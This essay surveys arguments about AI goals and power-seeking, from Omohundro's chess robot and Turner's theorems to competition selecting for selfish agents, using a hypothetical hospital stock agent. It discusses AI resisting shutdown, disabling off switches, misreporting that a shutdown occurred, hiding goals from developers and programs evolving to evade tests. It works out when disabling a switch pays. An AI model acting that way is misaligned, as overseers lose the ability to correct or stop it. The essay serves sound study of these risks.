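Dung answers that understanding morality does not entail caring about it. A superintelligence might give the best available answers about what it ought to do without being inclined to act on them. This challenges Railton's definition, which combines detecting with responding. A confidence trickster may detect loneliness as reliably as a good neighbour does, but he exploits it. A system that has to predict people needs to be good at detecting such things, but that ability alone does not make it respond kindly.

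Dung argues that to refute the thesis, critics would have to show that an agent cannot acquire certain abilities without having certain final goals. He thinks reinforcement learning is evidence against this, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any score they can define, as long as it doesn't earn rewards too rarely. He tends to treat the score as the system's final goal, but the stock agent could have earned the same score with either of two motives. He also leaves open whether a machine could become good at a wide range of real-world tasks whichever score it was trained on. If that took long practice at working with people, for instance, the practice might restrict which goals the machine ended up with, as Railton hopes.

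### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

*Moral realism* is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. A realist may hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, as it might discover new laws of physics, and act on them. This hope depends on three conditions, which Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. The view that moral judgement and motivation are linked in this way is called *moral internalism*.

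Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% rejected or leaned against it. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who hold both views may be quite small. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

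Dung argues that even the strong version would not make us safe. Internalists usually accept that a professor could lecture brilliantly on why cruelty is wrong and feel no reluctance to be cruel. They say that she is not sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong, because a sincere judgement would move her. They would have to say the same of a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, so the strong version does not rule out such a machine.

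A realist could reply that the machine has therefore missed an important truth and is not as intelligent as it seemed. In a rich sense of intelligence that may be so. But missing this truth need not make the machine any worse at predicting what people will do or at planning around them, and those are the abilities that would make it dangerous. (Whether moral truths apply to an agent that they leave unmoved is a separate question, about norms and not motives.)

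A machine that met the whole Tall Order might not spare us either. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality says the world should contain as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine moved by that morality would have reason to turn them into something that produces it more efficiently. Bostrom suggests a compromise if people could still choose the machine's values, in which it would convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave us the Milky Way.

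### Whether intelligence needs values to decide what is relevant

Heylighen argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values because an agent without values could not decide what to think about. His argument rests on the *frame problem*, the difficulty of picking out what matters to a decision from an endless number of facts and possible consequences. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Heylighen assumes a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than he says there are particles in the universe. Outside a game, the possibilities are unlimited. Animals manage because their values direct their attention to dangers and opportunities and away from most of the background.

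Heylighen says that language models have learned from human writing which next steps are plausible, and that the writers' values influenced what they wrote. If you ask a model to complete the phrase "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly condemn the killing. If you ask it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will not suggest feeding people into the machinery. He puts the probability of that suggestion at zero and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

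The frame problem is a serious objection to a machine that would check every possible action against a single goal, but the thesis does not require such a machine. Computers play chess better than any human without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they can estimate how promising a position is and concentrate on the better moves. Preferring some positions to others counts as a value in Heylighen's broad sense, but not a humane one. His account of animals leads to the same conclusion. A fox's values enable it to recognize what is relevant in a henhouse, but they do not protect the hens. So the frame problem shows that an intelligent agent must have some values, but not that those values must be kind.

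The argument works better as a forecast about systems trained on human text. Their sense of what is relevant comes from people, so they are less likely to pursue a completely alien goal than if their goals were chosen at random. But people also find some harmful actions plausible. Crime novels and court reports are full of plans for murder and theft, though Heylighen thinks it very unlikely that the training texts include any. In his example of the user facing dismissal, blackmail is a plausible way to save the job. He also accepts that intelligence and inhumane values can go together, since he warns that self-copying agents' intelligence would make them more dangerous than a computer virus.

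The stock agent also has to judge what is relevant. It has to notice prices, delivery times and how fast each ward uses saline, and ignore the colour of the vans. If its training never rewarded it for considering patients in other hospitals, it may ignore those patients too.

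## Self-preservation and power as means to other goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but we might still be able to predict some of the means it would use. Most people who want to open a bakery, run for parliament or ski across Greenland start by looking for money. Similarly, an agent that keeps hospitals stocked and an agent that plays chess both have to stay running to achieve their goals. An agent with no evolved drive to survive could therefore behave as if it had one.

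### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He derived these drives from planning rather than instinct.

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so if it can foresee somebody unplugging it, it will try to prevent that, even though its programmer never gave it an instinct for self-protection. According to a text on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, if you keep trying to unplug it, it will develop the subgoal of stopping you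 permanently. More computing power would improve its game, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. It would resist being made to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro compares it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

Omohundro also explains why an advanced system would be consistent enough to behave like this. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in circles for ever, burning petrol and never ending up better off by your own standards. Economists have shown that an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro expects that a system able to rewrite itself would remove any inconsistency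 before a rival could exploit it.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by the Utrecht University project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. Being unplugged is not part of that space, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to prevent it. This is right about ordinary chess programs. But Omohundro's robot has a model of itself and its surroundings, and the hospitals' stock agent has read an email about its own shutdown. The objection therefore does not refute the argument, but it does show that the agent must be able to foresee the shutdown and take some action that would affect it.

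Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 as *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Resources are useful whatever the agent's goal because, as LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains, it can turn matter and energy into extra hardware, backups or protection. Later writers often group all five as forms of power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), bases his case for concern on the hypothesis that strategic, intelligent agents will by default have incentives to gain and keep power.

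### Russell, LeCun and the coffee

Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay alive even if nobody programmed one in. Russell made the point more precise in 2019, in comments on LeCun's post of a Scientific American article LeCun had written with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments. Russell described a small artificial world in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell emphasised that the robot has no hatred and no built-in survival instinct.

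LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its drive to preserve itself disappears and you can turn it off. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards later. Even a superintelligent machine, he argued, would be vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses. A second machine built only to stop rogue machines would defeat it, given similar computing resources, because specialists beat generalists. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but carmakers fit brakes.

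Zador questioned whether pressing the button would be the best plan. He argued that killing people is risky because they would retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell was not reassured by a robot that nobody could switch off.

The argument then moved from the robot to its designers. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and had noticed afterwards. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio summed up by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting objectives right, while Russell was not, given what was at stake.

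LeCun's point about brakes is a good answer to the claim that every capable machine will resist shutdown, but a weaker one to Omohundro, who said only that machines would resist unless designers counteracted the tendency. If the chess robot resists learning draughts because that would change its goal, it would resist a new safeguard for the same reason, which would make adding safeguards later harder.

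### What it costs to disable the switch

Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 1 and failing at 0. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch first would take time and effort worth 0.02 but guarantee that the agent finishes, for a total of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, so the agent disables it.

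Now suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch. Disabling it then yields 0.88 and leaving it alone yields 0.90, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent is as intelligent as before, and staying on is still useful to it because it cannot finish the task once it is off. But the only way to make sure it stays on is to disable the switch, and the penalty for that is larger than the benefit.

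In general, an agent gains by disabling the switch when its total loss from doing so is less than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. In Russell's artificial world, the agent loses nothing by using the button, so even a tiny chance of shutdown is enough reason to use it. Zador was in effect saying that the loss would be large in reality.

The penalty works only within a narrow range. If the chance of shutdown rises to 0.2, leaving the switch alone yields 0.80 and disabling it yields 0.88, so disabling it is again the better choice. The same happens if the chance stays at 0.1 but the task is worth 10, because leaving the switch alone then yields 9 and disabling it yields 9.88. A penalty that works in everyday use can therefore fail when the stakes are high, which is when people most need it.

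Designers could make the penalty enormous, but they would still have to specify what it covers. An agent that loses points for cutting a wire might instead tell the engineers that the shutdown has already happened. Omohundro expects such workarounds, and says that a system given a revulsion against altering its own code might build another program to do the forbidden work. His prediction assumes that the revulsion applies only to the literal act. Someone who dislikes cheating at cards does not look for ways to cheat that the rules don't mention, and an agent that wanted its operators to stay in control would have no reason to look for a loophole. So it matters a good deal whether training gives an agent a fixed penalty for certain acts or a goal that includes the purpose of the limit.

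### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, said that everyone in the 2019 exchange had missed the real question, which was how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, given a particular environment and what we believe about the agent's possible objectives. Turner has done the best-known mathematical work on the subject, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to calculate that probability.

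In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Since we do not know how much it values each outcome, we draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four, even though the calculation assumes no fear of death. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, it would be the better choice in 99 cases out of 100.

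Turner and colleagues' result does not require the values to be independent. Suppose an agent values being off at 4 and the other outcomes at 3, 2 and 1, so that it wants to be off. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the 4 goes to an outcome that requires staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour one option over another, they mean that for any set of values, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the first option as favour the second.

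"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible sets of values. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome gets ½ on average, while an agent that can pick the better of two gets ⅔. Keeping options open is power-seeking in this sense. In Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts stays on one final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. For most ways of valuing the screens, including ones unrelated to the game's score, the best long-run policy avoids the ghosts.

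The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent's policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more reward.
- Reward depends only on the state the agent is in.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, and shutdown is a state it can never leave, while it could settle in several others.

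Under the last assumption, anything that happens only once is negligible in the long run. A one-off loss of 0.02 from disabling a switch would make no difference to such an agent, nor would a one-off penalty of 0.1.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the reshuffled versions are not equally likely in practice. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. They only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

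Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. Their *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any decision-maker that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, or by one of a wide range of other procedures, as long as changing a setting, such as its reward function, can steer it towards different outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the result to trained systems, but only to the extent that they optimize the reward developers trained them on, which training does not guarantee.

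### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks these theorems support only a small part of the argument for catastrophe. Showing that power would help agents with many different goals doesn't show that they would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even an agent that pursues power may not want much of it. Thorstad likes his monthly salary but doesn't want to rule the world. Anyone arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity has to show that many agents would pursue power to that extreme.

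A theorem about avoiding shutdown does not show this. It could help to explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was already bent on disempowering them, but not why an AI would be bent on it in the first place. (Less extreme behaviour can still be a serious problem, of course. A hospital has good reason to worry about a stock agent that quietly stays on after Friday, whether or not it has designs on the rest of the world.)

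Thorstad also objects to the counting, using an example that replaces the off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave. In each state, the agent counts sheep or does something equally innocent. If the toy case had nine such states in place of one, nine of the twelve possible outcomes would lie in Dreamland, and the agent would choose to go to sleep in three cases out of four. Either engineers can make shutdown attractive just by adding states to it, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it means that we cannot predict what the agent will do by counting outcomes. A defender could say that a running agent can bring about far more things worth caring about than a sleeping one. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents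 care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

His other objection is that reshuffling values, like counting possible goals, ignores how an agent comes to have its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became someone who would. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of reshufflings that make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become one.

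Thorstad is optimistic about training. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model recognized an atrocity when a user described one, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act halfway through a long task with its own off switch in reach. Experiments that put agents in that position are better evidence.

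Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires picked at random, and asks what follows. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take. If all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or improve her own mind would only delay her.

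People have told him that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. He replies that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this is already a claim about Sia's desires. His reply seems only half right. A more capable agent will fail less often and finish sooner, whatever it wants, but its ability does not determine whether it minds deceiving an engineer.

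Gallow finds that random desires make some choices more likely than others. Sia will tend towards actions that leave less to chance, keep her present desires intact, and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. In the toy case, a tendency to keep choices open looks much like a tendency to survive, because staying on also leaves the stock agent more choices. The two would differ if the engineers offered to keep the agent running without its email or purchasing account, since it would then survive with almost nothing left to choose. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he found support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. But the tendency to keep present desires matters for LeCun's plan to add safeguards later, because an agent that has it may not accept new desires.

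### When power predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions, but he thinks they contain some truth that can be stated more generally.

An agent's position determines which outcomes it can bring about, and with what probabilities. Tarsney says one position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other does and more. An agent that maximizes expected utility, and whose goals we know nothing about, is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, any such agent that has preferences at all will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some small risk to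 get there. Gallow warns that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is trivially true that power is valuable. Tarsney's definition does not mention the agent's ends, and it yields a prediction about the risks an agent would take.

Survival fits the definition, with some idealization. An agent that stays on can always do nothing. If the outcome is then the same as it would have been without the agent, staying on has closed off no possibilities. But this condition can fail for the stock agent. If the engineers will not start its replacement while it is running, the wards are worse off with an idle agent than with none, and an agent that cared about the wards might prefer to be shut down.

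Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise one outcome to a probability of ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each.

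| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | ⅓ | ½ |

The first agent wants protection against the single bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the single good one. No one definition of "more power" would predict both choices, so to predict what an agent will choose, we have to know something about how it got its goals.

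The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because that ability serves every set of goals at least as well as anything else could. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be most informative about AI systems with a good chance of something like total control, unless they are already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. It may provide little information about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people control only a small part of what happens and pursuing power is risky. Keeping any single system from getting close to total control would therefore also weaken its reason to seek it.

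Tarsney does not claim that future systems will have random goals, or that they will all maximize expected utility. He is sceptical of the argument that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. An agent might also be strongly averse to seeking power, and then nobody could be certain that it would do so. One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings by speaking up, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. But when agents want different things and neither will give way, as with the two hospitals when saline ran short, one has the power to get what it wants only if the other lacks the power to prevent it.

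### A drive that lasts only as long as its reason

A fox runs from hounds whether or not it has another goal to pursue. The coffee robot, by contrast, has no reason to stay on once its errand is over, or when its plan calls for a restart. LeCun also considers such derived goals much weaker than built-in ones, and again cites orangutans as evidence. Going by the arithmetic, though, their strength seems to vary. A student who doesn't enjoy exams may study for years because she wants to be a doctor, and an agent will protect itself as hard as its task makes worthwhile. Some tasks, such as keeping hospitals supplied with saline, also never end, whereas the coffee robot finishes its errand every morning.

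If the stock agent wants to stay on only because nobody will be placing the weekend's orders, the engineers can remove its reason to resist shutdown by placing the orders themselves or starting the replacement early. A cornered rat, by contrast, will fight for its life even if its young would be looked after. But resistance that depends on an agent's other goals is also harder to predict, because the agent may accept shutdown a hundred times when resisting isn't worth the effort and then resist the first time it is.

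The agent's lack of ill will makes no difference to a patient on the day the other hospital postpones her operation, but it may matter afterwards. The agent has no grudge to pursue, so if her hospital finds another supplier, the agent has no further reason to get in its way. But it also has no anger that an apology could calm, so if the hospital still needs the same saline, somebody has to change what the agent is trying to do or take away its purchasing account.

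## Whether competition among AI systems could select for selfish ones

Selection can act on things that are not alive, so the fact that AI has not gone through natural selection is less reassuring than Zador and LeCun suggest. Companies already copy, alter and abandon AI systems in large numbers, and a system's behaviour affects how many copies they make. Selfish behaviour could therefore spread even if no developer wanted it and no system had worked out, as Omohundro's chess robot would, that looking after itself was useful.

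### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: new members resemble the ones they came from.
- Differential fitness: some variants leave more successors than others.

When all three conditions hold, the variants that leave more successors become more common. None of the conditions involves genes, and Darwin published his theory decades before biologists recognized the role of DNA in inheritance. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety uses web browsers as an example. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, which was slow and unreliable, for browsers such as Chrome. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread to a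 rival company's product.

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet the conditions too. Different customers will adapt agents to their own needs, which produces variation. There is heredity because developers build new systems by modifying old ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. And people will adopt some agents more widely than others.

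He then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever its motive. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered. The mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so a gene that made males care for every cub would soon become rare, whether or not the lions understood why.

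Hendrycks expects competition between companies to have a similar effect on AI agents. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will sometimes earn its owner more. Checking all of an agent's work costs a company money, and after months without a mistake the company may stop checking. Agents also stay in use longer if they persuade their overseers that an off switch makes them unreliable, or if a power grid comes to depend on them. Careful developers could build considerate agents and still lose customers to careless developers. Hendrycks doubts that family ties or mutual favours, which sustain cooperation among animals, would make AIs considerate towards people. But he accepts that global coordination could prevent this competition.

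### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose a company sells the stock agent to thousands of hospitals and makes new copies in rounds. A quirk of training makes 1% of the copies tend to hoard supplies when they are scarce. The wards these copies serve rarely run out, so managers recommend them, and each round the company makes 5% more copies of the hoarding version than of the ordinary one.

At the start there is one hoarder for every 99 ordinary agents, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.05. After *n* rounds the ratio is 1.05ⁿ/99, which reaches 1 when *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2. The hoarders become the majority in the 95th round, which takes nearly eight years with monthly rounds and about three months with daily rounds. This happens without anyone at the company or the hospitals deciding that the agents should hoard.

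Now suppose the company tests its agents and discards 10% of the hoarding copies each round. Their growth relative to the ordinary agents is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so the ratio of hoarders to ordinary agents halves roughly every 12 rounds. Discarding anything over 4.8% a round is enough to make the hoarders decline, because 4.8% cancels their 5% advantage. If the company discards only 3%, the relative growth is 1.0185 and the hoarders still take over, after about 251 rounds. The test also has to tell the two versions apart, because discarding 10% of the ordinary agents as well would give the hoarders their whole advantage back.

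Whether the trait spreads depends on who controls the copying, and on whether they can detect the trait and want to remove it. If the agents made their own copies on rented servers, the company might have no chance to discard any.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He argues that AI will undergo it under Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers a farmer choosing which animals to breed, but he bases his prediction of selfishness on what happens when nobody chooses. Many breeds of dog are meek because people killed, or at least did not breed, the dogs that attacked them. Those dogs met Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies,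 but selection made them less aggressive.

Boudry and Friederich develop the point with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from a few parents, copying is accurate but not perfect, and small changes in design usually make small differences to success. An individual's success depends more on its own traits than on luck. Marginal cases include empires, which can grow at different rates without having anything that counts as offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

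AI development looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow features from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once, and they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich consider it most important that people with foresight decide which variants to keep.

Developers' ability to borrow from one another seems less reassuring than their foresight. Bacteria often pass genes to others that aren't their offspring, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Similarly, if one company's hoarding agent sold well, a competitor could copy it within weeks instead of waiting for its own agents to evolve the trait.

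Domestication can be judged by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this measure, because most choose their own mates, but AI systems are at present fully domesticated. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army might breed AI to be lethal. In such cases the danger comes from what the breeder wants, and most breeders have no use for an agent that wants to dominate them.

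Competition might force developers to accept traits they do not want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition need not make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want to survive, regulators set standards and accidents ruin reputations. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

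They admit that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. But they say people can direct selection without understanding the mechanism behind it. For most of history, breeders chose the animals they wanted without knowing about DNA. Plant breeders did, however, produce some poisonous potato varieties.

The comparison with flying works best where the buyer suffers from the defect, as airline passengers do when their plane crashes. When an agent hoards stock, the patients who suffer are in a hospital that never bought it, while its customers are very happy with it. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man selects only for his own good", which applies here too, since domestication tends to protect whoever does the selecting. A regulator could select on behalf of everyone else, but it would first have to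 notice that the agent was causing shortages elsewhere.

An agent might also understand how people were selecting it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent with this plan must already be selfish, so the plan cannot explain where selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they see no good reason to expect that. But an agent need not be selfish to hide its motives. An agent with any goal that its developers would train away has an instrumental reason to hide that goal. Boudry and Friederich do not answer this argument, which they set aside because it does not depend on natural selection.

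Boudry and Friederich concede that AI would be dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it copied itself without human supervision. They expect that such systems would seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They add that intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, in which case the process would still not be blind.

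Planning of that kind does not necessarily lead to good results. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three mathematical models of how a population adjusts to a changed environment. In the slowest, the population adapts only through selection. In another, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In the third, which is the fastest if learning is effective enough, agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. But if the agents evaluate the variants against the wrong target, generating more variants makes them converge faster on the wrong behaviour, while the measured results keep improving. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error in their model, though perhaps slowly.

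### Programs that copy themselves

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may arrive soon. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral.

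Boudry reports in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the three think evolving AI in an ecosystem scenario could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Viruses, for example, do damage without any intelligence.

TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports their claim that any imperfect control over reproduction, including breeding, will select for traits that escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the stock agent example, suppose the company's test catches one version of the hoarder only 2% of the time. Its relative growth is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, so it spreads while the hoarders that are easier to catch die out, and most of the remaining hoarding is the kind the test rarely detects.

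Experiments in digital evolution have produced similar effects. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper's evidence includes the Tierra and Avida systems. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. He placed a short self-copying program in a computer's memory and let copying errors create variants, which competed for space and processor time. Shorter programs soon appeared that could not copy themselves without using a neighbour's copying instructions. Because resisting these parasites was an advantage, resistant hosts evolved. Later, some programs came to cooperate and cheats exploited them, although Ray had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

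An experiment in Avida is an even closer parallel to the company's test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population's copying rate rose anyway. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs and resumed in the main environment. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the ordinary ones, programs evolved that used their fast method only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking the copying rate in the main environment.

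No program in Avida planned to deceive Ofria or knew that he existed. Boudry and Friederich are right that a deliberate deceiver must already have a motive to deceive, but a population can evolve to pass a test dishonestly without any of its members having such a motive. How far this applies to language models is less clear. Avida's programs were tiny, copying them took little computation, and a program persisted only by being copied. A large language model is expensive to run, and people usually decide whether to run it.

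Selection also needs something that copies itself, and replication can appear without anyone designing or rewarding it. In 2006, Gregory Studer and Hod Lipson described a simulation of molecubes, simple robotic blocks that could turn and attach to one another. Structures formed that built copies of themselves out of other blocks, although the simulation didn't reward replication.

A system can replicate without having a motive to do so, however. A fire spreads from house to house, but it does not look for another way across when it meets a river. Similarly, the block structures made copies when suitable blocks happened to be in reach, which does not require them to steer towards having copies. A stock agent that tried a second data centre after the first refused to host a copy would be steering towards that outcome. If copies vary, selection can act on them, and it might then favour structures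 that do get round obstacles. Cicala (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also found that the demands of solving problems shaped how programs copied themselves, and that copying in turn changed which solutions evolved.

### How close AI is to running wild

Boudry answered the three in a commentary in PNAS in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. He objected to their warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI because the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, whereas people have controlled AI systems for as long as those systems have existed.

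Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say they meant the comparison as a point about precaution, because regulators could have restricted the known routes by which new diseases reach people. They also argue that breeding can go wrong because breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 99% chance of missing the failure, but doing a million tasks a day would produce about one disaster a day.

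They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models broke into other machines and made unauthorized copies there. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. But they argue that a system with the ability could leave the breeder's control, and that nobody should wait for certainty when society could collapse.

Boudry replied on his blog that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dog with a rare flaw in its temperament can harm only the people it meets. A flaw in a language model is present in every copy, and millions of people may be using the model by the time the flaw shows.

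He also thinks that people who appeal to precaution tend to ignore the harm of doing without a technology. Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. A parasite that wipes out its only host dies too, so this may be some comfort about AI that needs people. But an AI that could run its own data centres would survive without them.

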